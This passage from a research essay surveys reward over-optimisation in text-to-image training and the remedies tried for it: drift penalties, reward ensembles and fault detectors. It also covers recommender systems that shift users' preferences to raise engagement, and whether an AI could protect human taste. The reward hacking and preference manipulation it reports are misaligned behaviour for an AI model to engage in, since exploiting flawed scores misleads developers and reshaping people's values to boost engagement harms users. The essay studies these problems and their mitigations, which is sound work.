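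The paper doesn't explain how Shekhar and Zhang collected the human preferences for this curve, so the exact position of the peak deserves little trust. The shape is more believable because it matches earlier results. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) recounts a 2023 finding by Gao and colleagues that the true reward at first grows roughly with the square root of the drift, so that quadrupling the drift roughly doubles the gain, then declines beyond some point. Both the gain and the turning point must depend on how many human comparisons the reward model was fitted to, so a model fitted to more comparisons should allow more drift before the true reward declines.

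This result supports part of Manheim's claim. A learned taste does become less reliable as images move further from its training data, and the learned score alone doesn't show when this happens, because it is still rising when people's preference starts to fall. But extrapolation works for a while, and before that point optimisation does produce images that people prefer.

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) examines over-optimisation, which this literature usually calls "reward hacking". The researchers trained the image generator Janus-Pro on the reward model HPS. The HPS score and the LAION aesthetic score rose, while measures of whether the right objects were in the right places fell. Shortly after 1,200 steps, the HPS and aesthetic scores began to collapse too. The pictures had striking, over-saturated colours, and some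 had duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets or a human body merged with a bear's head. Faults like these appeared under every reward the researchers tried.

Training on different reward models changes pictures in different ways. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, found that training on the reward model HPSv2 made pictures over-saturated, while training on another, UnifiedReward, made them unnaturally dark. If both scores still tracked the same human taste after that much optimisation, they would change pictures in similar ways.

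Training can also make a generator's pictures less varied without making any single picture worse. When Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore without a drift penalty, automatic measures of image quality did not fall, but the pictures converged on one style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical results. Hong and colleagues note that a similar loss of variety had already appeared in 2023 in generators trained with an earlier method, DRaFT. Guo and colleagues found it hard to get unattractive pictures from some generators, which may have a milder form of the same problem.

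Only one of these three failures comes from extrapolating taste. People tend to like somewhat vivid colours, but the over-saturated pictures go past the point where that liking holds, much as the modeller's straight line did with sweetness. The merged bear is mostly a failure of perception. Hong and colleagues had people assemble 202 pairs of pictures, each with one sound picture and one with visible faults. HPS scored the sound picture higher in only 53% of pairs, and the LAION predictor in 42%. The sameness comes from scoring pictures one at a time, much as with Yudkowsky's mind without boredom, but here an engineer can restore some variety by changing one number.

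### Penalties for drift

That number is β. With the penalty switched on, Liu and colleagues' generator kept its variety and raised its PickScore from 21.72 to 23.31, almost as high as the 23.41 it reached without the penalty. The penalty mattered more when they trained the generator to draw the right number of objects in the right places. Accuracy rose from 63% to 95% with or without it, but an automatic measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty and only to 4.01 with it. Training took longer with the penalty, and the generator still over-optimised on some prompts.

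Training can instead be stopped before the collapse, but *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) argues that this doesn't address the cause. Liu and colleagues also found that a penalty is not equivalent to stopping early, because with enough training the penalty allows nearly the full score without the damage.

A penalty on every picture also holds back improvements that people would welcome, so He et al. tried to penalise only the suspicious ones. For each picture, they calculated the share of its batch that it beat on the score being optimised, then subtracted the average share it beat on two other reward models. A picture that beats 95% of its batch on the first score but averages only 30% on the others has a difference of 0.65, and its first score is probably inflated by an error. The penalty applied to roughly the 10% of pictures with the largest differences.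 They also updated the reference generator from time to time, so that the penalty did not tie training to an outdated starting point, and gave extra credit to good pictures that were unlike the rest of their group.

Their main tests rewarded legible text and correct composition, not beauty, but they measured what happened to the preference scores meanwhile. These are the results of 600 steps of training on legible text:

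| Training | Text accuracy | HPSv3 score | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| No penalty, advantages not divided by the spread | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| The same, with a penalty on every picture | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| Penalty on suspicious pictures only, plus credit for variety | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |

The selective penalty kept nearly all of the accuracy gain and nearly all of the variety. No people rated these pictures, so the evidence that they still looked good comes from HPSv3, which has its own biases.

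The third row tests a different remedy, which is to stop dividing by the spread of the scores. That division makes tiny differences count as much as large ones. Four pictures that score 0.301, 0.302, 0.303 and 0.304 get advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as four that score 1, 2, 3 and 4. Even if the reward model can't distinguish the first four reliably, training still pushes hard towards whichever scored highest. Leaving out the division helped a little but was far from enough.

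Wang and colleagues blame the same amplification. To avoid it, they have a model compare the pictures in pairs and use each picture's share of wins as its reward. They report that this substantially reduced over-optimisation and raised the overall prompt-following score on their own benchmark by 5.84 percentage points. Their explanation is incomplete, because their formula also divides the shares of wins by their spread, so a consistent ranking of the four pictures above would produce the same advantages as before. Much of the benefit may come from comparisons being easier to get right than scores, which is also why annotators usually choose between pictures instead of grading them.

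### Averaging several reward models

If each reward model has its own quirks, averaging several should cancel some of them. Two related studies tested this on inpainting, which is filling in a missing part of a picture. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *FOLLOW-YOUR-PREFERENCE*, generated 16 candidate fillings for each picture and used one of nine reward models to pick the best and worst. They then trained the generator to make the best more likely relative to the worst. For their ensemble, they ranked the candidates with every reward model and averaged the ranks.

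GPT-4 graded the results out of 100 on two benchmarks, BrushBench and EditBench. The table shows two generators, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill.

| What picked the training examples | BrushNet, BrushBench | BrushNet, EditBench | FLUX, BrushBench | FLUX, EditBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 79.4 | 57.0 | 83.9 | 67.0 |
| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 57.7 | 84.7 | 68.2 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 59.6 | 84.2 | 67.1 |
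| HPSv3 | 80.6 | 57.5 | 84.6 | 68.1 |
| Average rank under all nine | 82.2 | 59.0 | 84.6 | 67.5 |

The ensemble never came first, but it was useful with both generators, whereas PickScore helped BrushNet much more than FLUX. BrushNet already makes vibrant pictures, and FLUX makes plainer ones. HPSv2 rewards bright light, vivid colours and intricate composition, so it improved FLUX's pictures but overdid these qualities in BrushNet's. As BrushNet trained on more examples chosen by HPSv2, most of the reward models' scores kept rising, but GPT-4's grade fell in the later stages.

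Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Follow-Your-Preference++*, looked in HPSv2's training data for the source of its bias towards vivid colours. GPT-4 rated the colour of 1,000 preferred pictures about 4 points higher than that of the rejected ones. In PickScore's data, the difference was close to zero. This explains HPSv2's bias well, but not why PickScore would favour muted colours, as the researchers believe it does. PickScore may not reward colour much either way.

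The follow-up also found that the original ensemble was still vulnerable to over-optimisation. Averaging reduces only the errors that the models don't share. If each model's score has a shared error with variance 1 and an independent error with variance 4, the total error variance is 5 for one model and 1 + 4/9, or 1.44, for an average of nine. Adding more models can't bring it below 1. Image reward models share many of their errors because several started from CLIP and were trained on similar pictures.

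Yuan and colleagues therefore tried a calibrated ensemble that also accounts for how decisively a candidate beats the others across models. It raised GPT-4's grade on BrushBench from 83.1 to 83.7 for BrushNet and from 87.6 to 88.5 for FLUX. Simply dropping the weakest of the nine reward models did at least as well, with grades of 83.7 and 89.0. The calibrated version also strengthened the shared biases, which the researchers had to offset by giving extra weight to two models without preference training.

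GPT-4 is also a machine judge, but its choices matched those of volunteers on 86% of 500 pairs, compared with 82% for HPSv2 and 80% for PickScore. Volunteers in a blind test also favoured the generators trained with the ensemble.

### New labels and separate scores

A more direct approach is to ask people again, this time about the pictures that the optimised generator actually makes. Hong and colleagues did this with only about 200 generated pictures, which people had marked as sound or faulty. They used these to refine the wording of a question asking a general vision-language model whether a picture contains unrealistic faults. The model's answers identified the sound picture in 80% of their test pairs, though that figure overstates its accuracy if some of the test pictures were also used to choose the wording.

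They then added this score to HPS and trained the larger version of Janus-Pro again. GPT-4o graded the pictures from 0 to 1:

| Training | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS and an object detector | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPS and the score for faults | 0.661 | 0.582 |

Training on HPS alone made pictures more attractive but less realistic. Adding the extra score reversed the loss of realism but removed most of the aesthetic gain. Some of that gain was probably just the exaggerated colour, but we can't tell from the grades how much of the gain people would miss.

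Other teams keep improving the main reward model. Ma and colleagues trained one generator on HPSv3 and another, by the same method, on its 2026 successor, HPSv3++. They report that twelve annotators preferred the second generator's pictures 77.5% of the time. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) describes a reward model that keeps learning during optimisation by comparing the generator's pictures with high-quality reference images, which makes an error harder to exploit for long. For *Z-Reward*, researchers tracked realism, aesthetics, physical plausibility and fit to the prompt separately. All four rose, with realism and aesthetics rising fastest, and blind human judgments also showed an improvement.

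In *DiT-Reward* (2026), training raised the learned score from −0.94 to 5.06, which shows only that the generator can raise that score. Stronger evidence is that two outside judges preferred the generator's pictures overall to those from HPSv3-based training at every checkpoint.

People often prefer the images that moderate optimisation produces. The remedies delay the point where the score and human preference diverge, but none of these experiments shows that they prevent the divergence.

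### Networks that predict beyond natural images

Learned models can sometimes make accurate predictions outside their training data. In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, for example, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) fitted a network's features to the activity of neurons in V4, a middle stage of the visual system, in macaque monkeys. They then used the network to synthesise images intended to activate chosen recording sites as strongly as possible. The images looked like strange textures and typically produced about 40% more activity than the natural images tested.

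Human perception can follow a network's predictions too. In *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) made small changes to photographs to try to make people see a different kind of object. Changes designed with an ordinary network had little effect. But when the researchers used a network trained to resist misleading alterations, a method called adversarial training, changes of the same size often made people report the intended object.

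Both of those networks recognise ordinary photographs well, but only one remained reliable when the researchers optimised images against it. A model's accuracy on familiar pictures therefore doesn't show how far it can extrapolate, and the right kind of training can help it extrapolate further. None of the image reward models above is known to have had such training.

Both experiments test general-purpose vision, not the weights that turn features into liking. Tasters did prefer the altered beers, but the concentrations in those beers stayed within the normal range. So although the best evidence that a learned feature can guide synthesis comes from experiments on vision, the clearest failures involve liking.

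### When the real thing loses

Even if a model predicted people's responses perfectly, optimising images for it might produce results they would not want. Biologists call an exaggerated stimulus "supernormal" when it draws a stronger response than the natural one. Herring gull chicks beg by pecking at the red spot on a parent's bill. Tinbergen and Perdeck found in 1950 that a thin red rod with white bands drew more pecks than a lifelike model of a gull's head. Male Australian jewel beetles try to mate with brown beer bottles, which are larger and shinier than any female. A model could correctly predict that these animals respond most to the rod and the bottle, but the animals get neither food nor offspring from them.

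People judge faces in a similar way. For *Facial shape and judgements of female attractiveness*, Perrett, May and Yoshikawa (1994) blended photographs of the women whom raters found most attractive. People preferred this blend to a blend of the whole group, and liked it even more when the researchers exaggerated the differences between the two blends. An image generator that exaggerated these differences would be following human taste correctly, at least up to a point.

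Whether that is bad depends on what the judgment is for. The chick pecks to get food, which the rod can't provide, so its preference is a mistake, but someone who enjoys an exaggerated portrait may not be making one. The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran and the philosopher William Hirstein argued in *The Science of Art* (1999) that artists exaggerate on purpose, as a caricaturist does, and that this is part of why art pleases. On their view, people value the supernormal picture, and a critic who objects to it needs a better reason than that it is unnatural.

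What people choose can differ from what they enjoy. Hall and colleagues (2019) let 20 adults eat as much as they wanted on an ultra-processed diet for two weeks and a minimally processed diet for two weeks. They ate about 500 calories a day more on the ultra-processed diet, but did not rate its meals as significantly more pleasant. A reward model trained on how much they ate would score the ultra-processed diet higher, while one trained on their ratings would not. PickScore learned from the pictures users chose, so its scores may not reflect how much people enjoy a picture.

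Time also matters. The raters in Perrett's study saw each face briefly, and the annotators behind HPSv3 chose between two pictures and moved on. Brielmann and Dayan's equation implies that the picture people value most at first sight may not be the one they value most after a month of seeing it on the wall. Researchers could test this by optimising pictures for people's first ratings, hanging them in those people's homes beside ordinary ones, and asking a month later which they want to keep.

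## Whether an AI could protect a taste it has not learned

An AI that can't predict which picture someone will still want after a month can at least leave the pictures on their wall alone. Q Home extends this idea to everything people value, writing in the comments on *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* that a useful AI only has to be one that "doesn't affect human values in large and unintended ways".

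Protecting a taste without having learned it is much easier in some cases than in others. An AI can avoid damaging someone's tongue without knowing what they like to eat. But to cook for them every day without changing what they like, it would need to know how its cooking affects their taste.

### An AI cook

Q Home distinguishes three ways of caring about food, and each would require different knowledge from an AI that cooks for a family.

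If the family cares about the experience of eating, the cook has to predict which dinners they will enjoy, including dinners unlike any they have rated, so it faces the whole problem of learning taste. It may predict wrongly, as with the dessert that was far too sweet. It could also produce the experience by means the family would reject. Miracle berries make lemons taste sweet, and a cook that aimed only at the experience might slip some into breakfast instead of buying better fruit.

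They may instead care that particular chemicals give particular experiences, such as vanillin tasting of vanilla. The cook would then need to know a lot of chemistry. The 226 measurements of Belgian beers left about a third of the variation in average appreciation unexplained, so a cook that preserved a similar set of measured properties might still lose something people enjoy. It might also refuse a cheap substitute that no diner could tell from the original.

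Or they may want the present connection between chemicals and experiences to stay as it is, whatever it is. This requires the least knowledge. The cook has to know what alters tongues, noses and brains, such as scalding soup or a drug that dulls the sense of taste, but not which foods the family likes. However, the cook could keep the connection intact and still serve terrible dinners for a year, with cold porridge every night and every spice in the house thrown out.

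A strict version of this rule would also forbid changes that people need, such as taking a medicine that makes food taste odd. Q Home would have the AI check whether a change is necessary. A patient who knows nothing about the body can still object to a doctor who wants to alter something in it without considering whether that is necessary. Q Home concedes that this check is probably hard and might require another new idea.

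Preserving the connection between chemicals and experiences is much like preserving the algorithm of Q Home's pseudorandom number generator, which doesn't require predicting its output. A toy generator shows what this kind of protection leaves out. Its rule is

next number = (5 × current number + 3) mod 16

where "mod 16" means the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 7, it produces 6, 1, 8, 11. If someone resets the current number to 2, it produces 13, 4, 7, 6. The algorithm is intact, but the outputs that follow are different.

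A person's taste changes with everything they eat, see and hear. If an AI protects only the process by which taste changes, it can still push someone's taste almost anywhere by choosing what they encounter. Protecting their current taste as well would stop a cook from cooking for them, because every dinner changes it a little, so somebody has to decide which changes count as damage.

### Changed compared with what?

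Tastes change without any AI. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* describes two lines of research on repetition. People who rate something every time they see it tend to rate it lower as they see it more, while people who rate it only after seeing it repeatedly tend to like it more. So whether a song grows on a listener might depend partly on whether a music app keeps asking for a rating. Teachers, critics and friends also change a person's tastes, often on purpose and with that person's approval, so an AI can't treat every change as damage.

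Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose two baselines for recommenders, the systems that choose which videos, songs or posts to show people. They represent a person's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, uₜ, and an item as another list, xₜ. The item's value to the person is the sum of the products, uₜ · xₜ. They then measure how far a recommender has shifted someone's preferences by

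D = Σ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜ(safe)]

E is the average over what the person might choose, and uₜ(safe) stands for preferences that the designers trust. Suppose a listener starts with preferences of 1 for jazz and 0 for metal, and a recommender moves them to 0.2 and 0.9. If she then picks a metal track, she values it at 0.9 but would have valued it at 0 before, so this choice adds 0.9 to D.

One baseline for judging a change in someone's preferences is their initial preferences, which makes any change suspicious. The other is the preferences they would have developed with a recommender that showed items at random. Carroll and colleagues call the shifts that happen under such a recommender "natural". But random selection isn't neutral, because it depends on what is in the catalogue. If half the pictures are AI-generated portraits, about half the pictures shown will be too.

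In simulations, the researchers trained some recommenders only to keep users engaged. Others also got credit for items that users would have valued under each baseline. The table shows how much value simulated users got from their choices, judged by three sets of preferences.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | "Natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
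| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-term, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty engaged users the most, but with things they would originally have found worthless. The penalty largely prevented this and reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that changing people's preferences would increase engagement, so these figures are weak evidence of how strongly real recommenders change taste.

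Calculating the penalty before releasing a recommender also requires a model of how people's preferences would change under a system that nobody has used yet. The researchers trained such a model on simulated histories and used it to train and check new recommenders. It ranked the recommenders correctly but greatly overestimated the one that most needed a warning, the long-term recommender without a penalty. It estimated that recommender's total across the three measures at 7.17, when the true total was 3.36. Its estimate for the penalised one was 15.15, close to the true 15.52. This is Manheim's worry about extrapolation again, and it makes protecting people from gradual influence look harder than predicting their next rating.

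*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) raises another difficulty, which is that some people welcome the changes recommendations make to their preferences. Neither baseline can separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. Nor can a proposal by Everitt and colleagues, which removes a system's incentive to manipulate people by serving them according to the preferences they would have had without it. Telling the changes apart requires learning people's meta-preferences, which are their preferences about what to prefer. To protect taste, a system would then have to learn something people may find even harder to express than the taste itself.

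### Harm through what people see

An AI can also do harm by changing what the evaluator has to judge, without altering the evaluator. Q Home's test for acceptable side effects would probably miss this. The test allows an AI to change someone's mental state if they simply notice a pink car, but not if the car has strange subliminal effects on them. Generated pictures mostly affect people in the first way, by being looked at.

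In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) asked 27 image generators for pictures of people, such as "a female doctor", without mentioning looks. Human raters then judged a sample of the pictures. Twenty-three generators had enough rated pictures to compare, and raters found the faces from all 23 more attractive than photographs of real people, by 0.34 to 2.06 points on a 7-point scale.

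The researchers then had 570 Americans assess job applicants. Some saw profiles with ordinary photographs, some with retouched versions, and some with AI-generated faces chosen for their attractiveness. Every group also saw the same twelve real candidates, mixed in with the others. People who had seen the AI faces advanced 72.5% of these twelve to an interview, compared with 77.4% among people who had seen ordinary photographs. They also rated the twelve 0.15 points lower for hireability and 0.17 lower for trustworthiness, from averages of about 5.2. Retouched faces had no such effect.

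The effects are small, and two of the three p-values were only just below 0.05. The AI faces averaged 5.75 for attractiveness and the ordinary ones 2.99, a wider gap than any generator produced on average, so everyday exposure may have a smaller effect. The experiment also measured hiring and trust rather than liking. But older experiments found that seeing very attractive people lowers ratings of other people's looks. If the same kind of contrast explains these results, the evaluator has not changed, but it judges real people less favorably because of what it has just seen.

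Developers could try to monitor the supply with a learned score, but here the scores got the trend wrong. Automated measures showed the gap between Midjourney's faces and photographs shrinking from 0.88 standard deviations in version 6 to 0.36 in version 8, while human ratings showed it growing from 0.97 to 1.62 points. Alvero and colleagues suspect that models trained on real photographs miss what people find appealing in newer synthetic faces, but they did not test this.

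Viewers may not notice the change either. In *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, 2026), 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was human-made and were asked to name a favourite. Even among those most hostile to AI art, between a third and two fifths named an AI-generated picture that they believed a person had made. *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence* reports that people who saw no labels preferred AI-generated artworks to human paintings in a similar style. These viewers may therefore be better off, by their own standards, with the new supply of pictures, at least when each picture is considered on its own.

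### Whether the supply is narrowing

Pictures that are each likeable may still leave people with less to choose from. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected an image generator to a model that describes images, so that each description became the next prompt. All 700 runs ended in one of about twelve motifs, such as stormy lighthouses and palatial interiors. No person made any choices during the runs, so the models can converge without the influence of human taste.

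*Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions* (Youngblood, Nusz and Simon, 2026) examines competitions between people on the website Artbreeder. Each competition starts from one image, which users remix with AI tools before remixing each other's results. Across 368 competitions, the pictures changed less with each round of remixing. Their novelty rose for the first six to nine hours and then fell by about 0.3 standard deviations. The share of pictures that were close-up portraits of women rose by 3.3 percentage points, while the share showing landscapes and architecture fell by 5.1.

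Users gave slightly more likes to the more novel pictures, so a dislike of novelty doesn't seem to have caused the drift. The rule that users keep some aspect of the original may have contributed. Youngblood and colleagues could not separate the effect of the users' choices from that of the models.

Over a longer period, the results are less discouraging. Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025), in *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, followed 31,076 artists on an online platform from 2021 to 2023 and counted works with subjects at the edge of what anyone there had attempted. Artists who used AI contributed 2.2% more of these works than similar artists who didn't, but only because they made more work overall. With equal output, they would have contributed 2.1% fewer. Novel work also became less concentrated among the artists who used AI, with the top tenth's share falling from nearly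 35% to about 23%.

These results are compatible with the drift on Artbreeder. Zhou and colleagues compared written descriptions of what each work depicts, so works showing different subjects in the same glossy style would count as varied. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found a similar split in computer programs, where the way people wrote the code became more alike but the strategies behind it did not noticeably converge. In a creative search task, *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) found that mixed groups of people and AI agents performed best and kept their guesses highly diverse. AI evidently doesn't reduce variety everywhere, and whether art is becoming more uniform depends on which differences researchers measure.

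### When people adapt to the model

Someone who asks a generator for a murky kitchen and keeps getting a sunny one may eventually stop asking. Guo and colleagues call this "reversed alignment", in which developers align a generator with a collective preference and its users then align themselves with the generator. The person may only have learned what the tool will make, but if they come to prefer sunny kitchens, their taste has changed. Guo and colleagues argue that reversed alignment happens but don't measure it.

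Experiments on simpler judgments make it plausible that an AI could shift people's taste. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people estimated what percentage of dots were moving right, alongside an algorithm whose estimates were about 25 points too high. After five rounds, the estimates of a group of 50 people had shifted by about 5 points in the same direction (d = 0.72, a fairly large effect). They answered before seeing the algorithm's estimate each time, so they weren't copying it.

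In another version, an accurate algorithm and a biased one influenced people equally, but people said the accurate one had influenced them more. Questions about dots have right answers, unlike judgments of paintings, so the effect on taste could be weaker or stronger. *Dual-pathway processing of AI-generated Chinese ink painting* notes that its participants saw each picture only once, and calls for studies that follow viewers over repeated exposure.

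Guo and colleagues also borrow the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of *value capture*, which happens when people meet a simplified version of a rich value, usually a number, and base their decisions on that instead. A walker may start to care about the step count, or a student about the grade average. Numbers have an advantage because they are clear. Guo and colleagues see the same thing in reward scores, which replace the goal of making beautiful images with that of making images with high scores.

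That describes how developers train generators, whereas Nguyen is concerned with how people reason. A closer match to his concern would be an illustrator who abandons a drawing she loves because it scored 5, about the same as *The Scream* scored on HPSv3. An AI tool could reduce this risk without a model of her taste by not showing her the score.

### Asking, preserving variety and limiting influence

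An AI that asks people before it changes anything leaves the judging to them. But it still has to work out which changes are worth asking about, and people can't report an influence they haven't noticed. A listener who has come to love metal will probably say she is happy with her new taste, because she is judging it by that same taste. Asking her before the change is fairer, but then the AI has to predict the change well enough to describe it. Interviews like those by Abe and colleagues might help, though 25 of their 30 participants were men.

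Preserving variety takes less knowledge of any one person. A music service can keep Beethoven's late quartets available without knowing who will want them. But it needs a way to measure variety, and therefore some idea of which differences matter to listeners. Otherwise, it could count a thousand recordings that differ only in volume as varied.

People may also not choose variety when they can. In *Beyond Centralization* (2026), a trial that let users adjust their own recommendations, standard recommendations had a click rate of 65.4%, compared with 62.1% for a more varied selection. The paper concludes that variety works best as an option under the user's control. Such an option respects each person's choice, but *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) links feedback loops in recommenders to a long-term loss of diversity, for individuals and for users as a whole. If most people leave the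 option off, creators may stop making the unusual things that a few people still want.

A crude way to limit an AI's influence on a person is to cap how much of what they see is made or chosen by the AI. This is less demanding than Carroll and colleagues' penalty because it requires only counting. But nobody knows where to set the cap, and one low enough to be safe might rule out much of what makes the system useful.

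Rules about methods have a related weakness. Charlie Steiner points out that what counts as an easy or normal action depends on the technology available. An AI that paints cars today might switch to holograms, or to tampering with people's minds, once those became easy. Q Home replies that even if people invent something, such as a drug, that affects them in complicated ways, an AI need not build similar things on its own initiative.

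A workable arrangement for the family with the AI cook might be for it to cook three nights a week, leave their recipes and sense of taste unchanged, and ask the parents before trying to teach the children to like anchovies. It could follow these rules while knowing very little about taste, but it would have to learn much more to cook good dinners.
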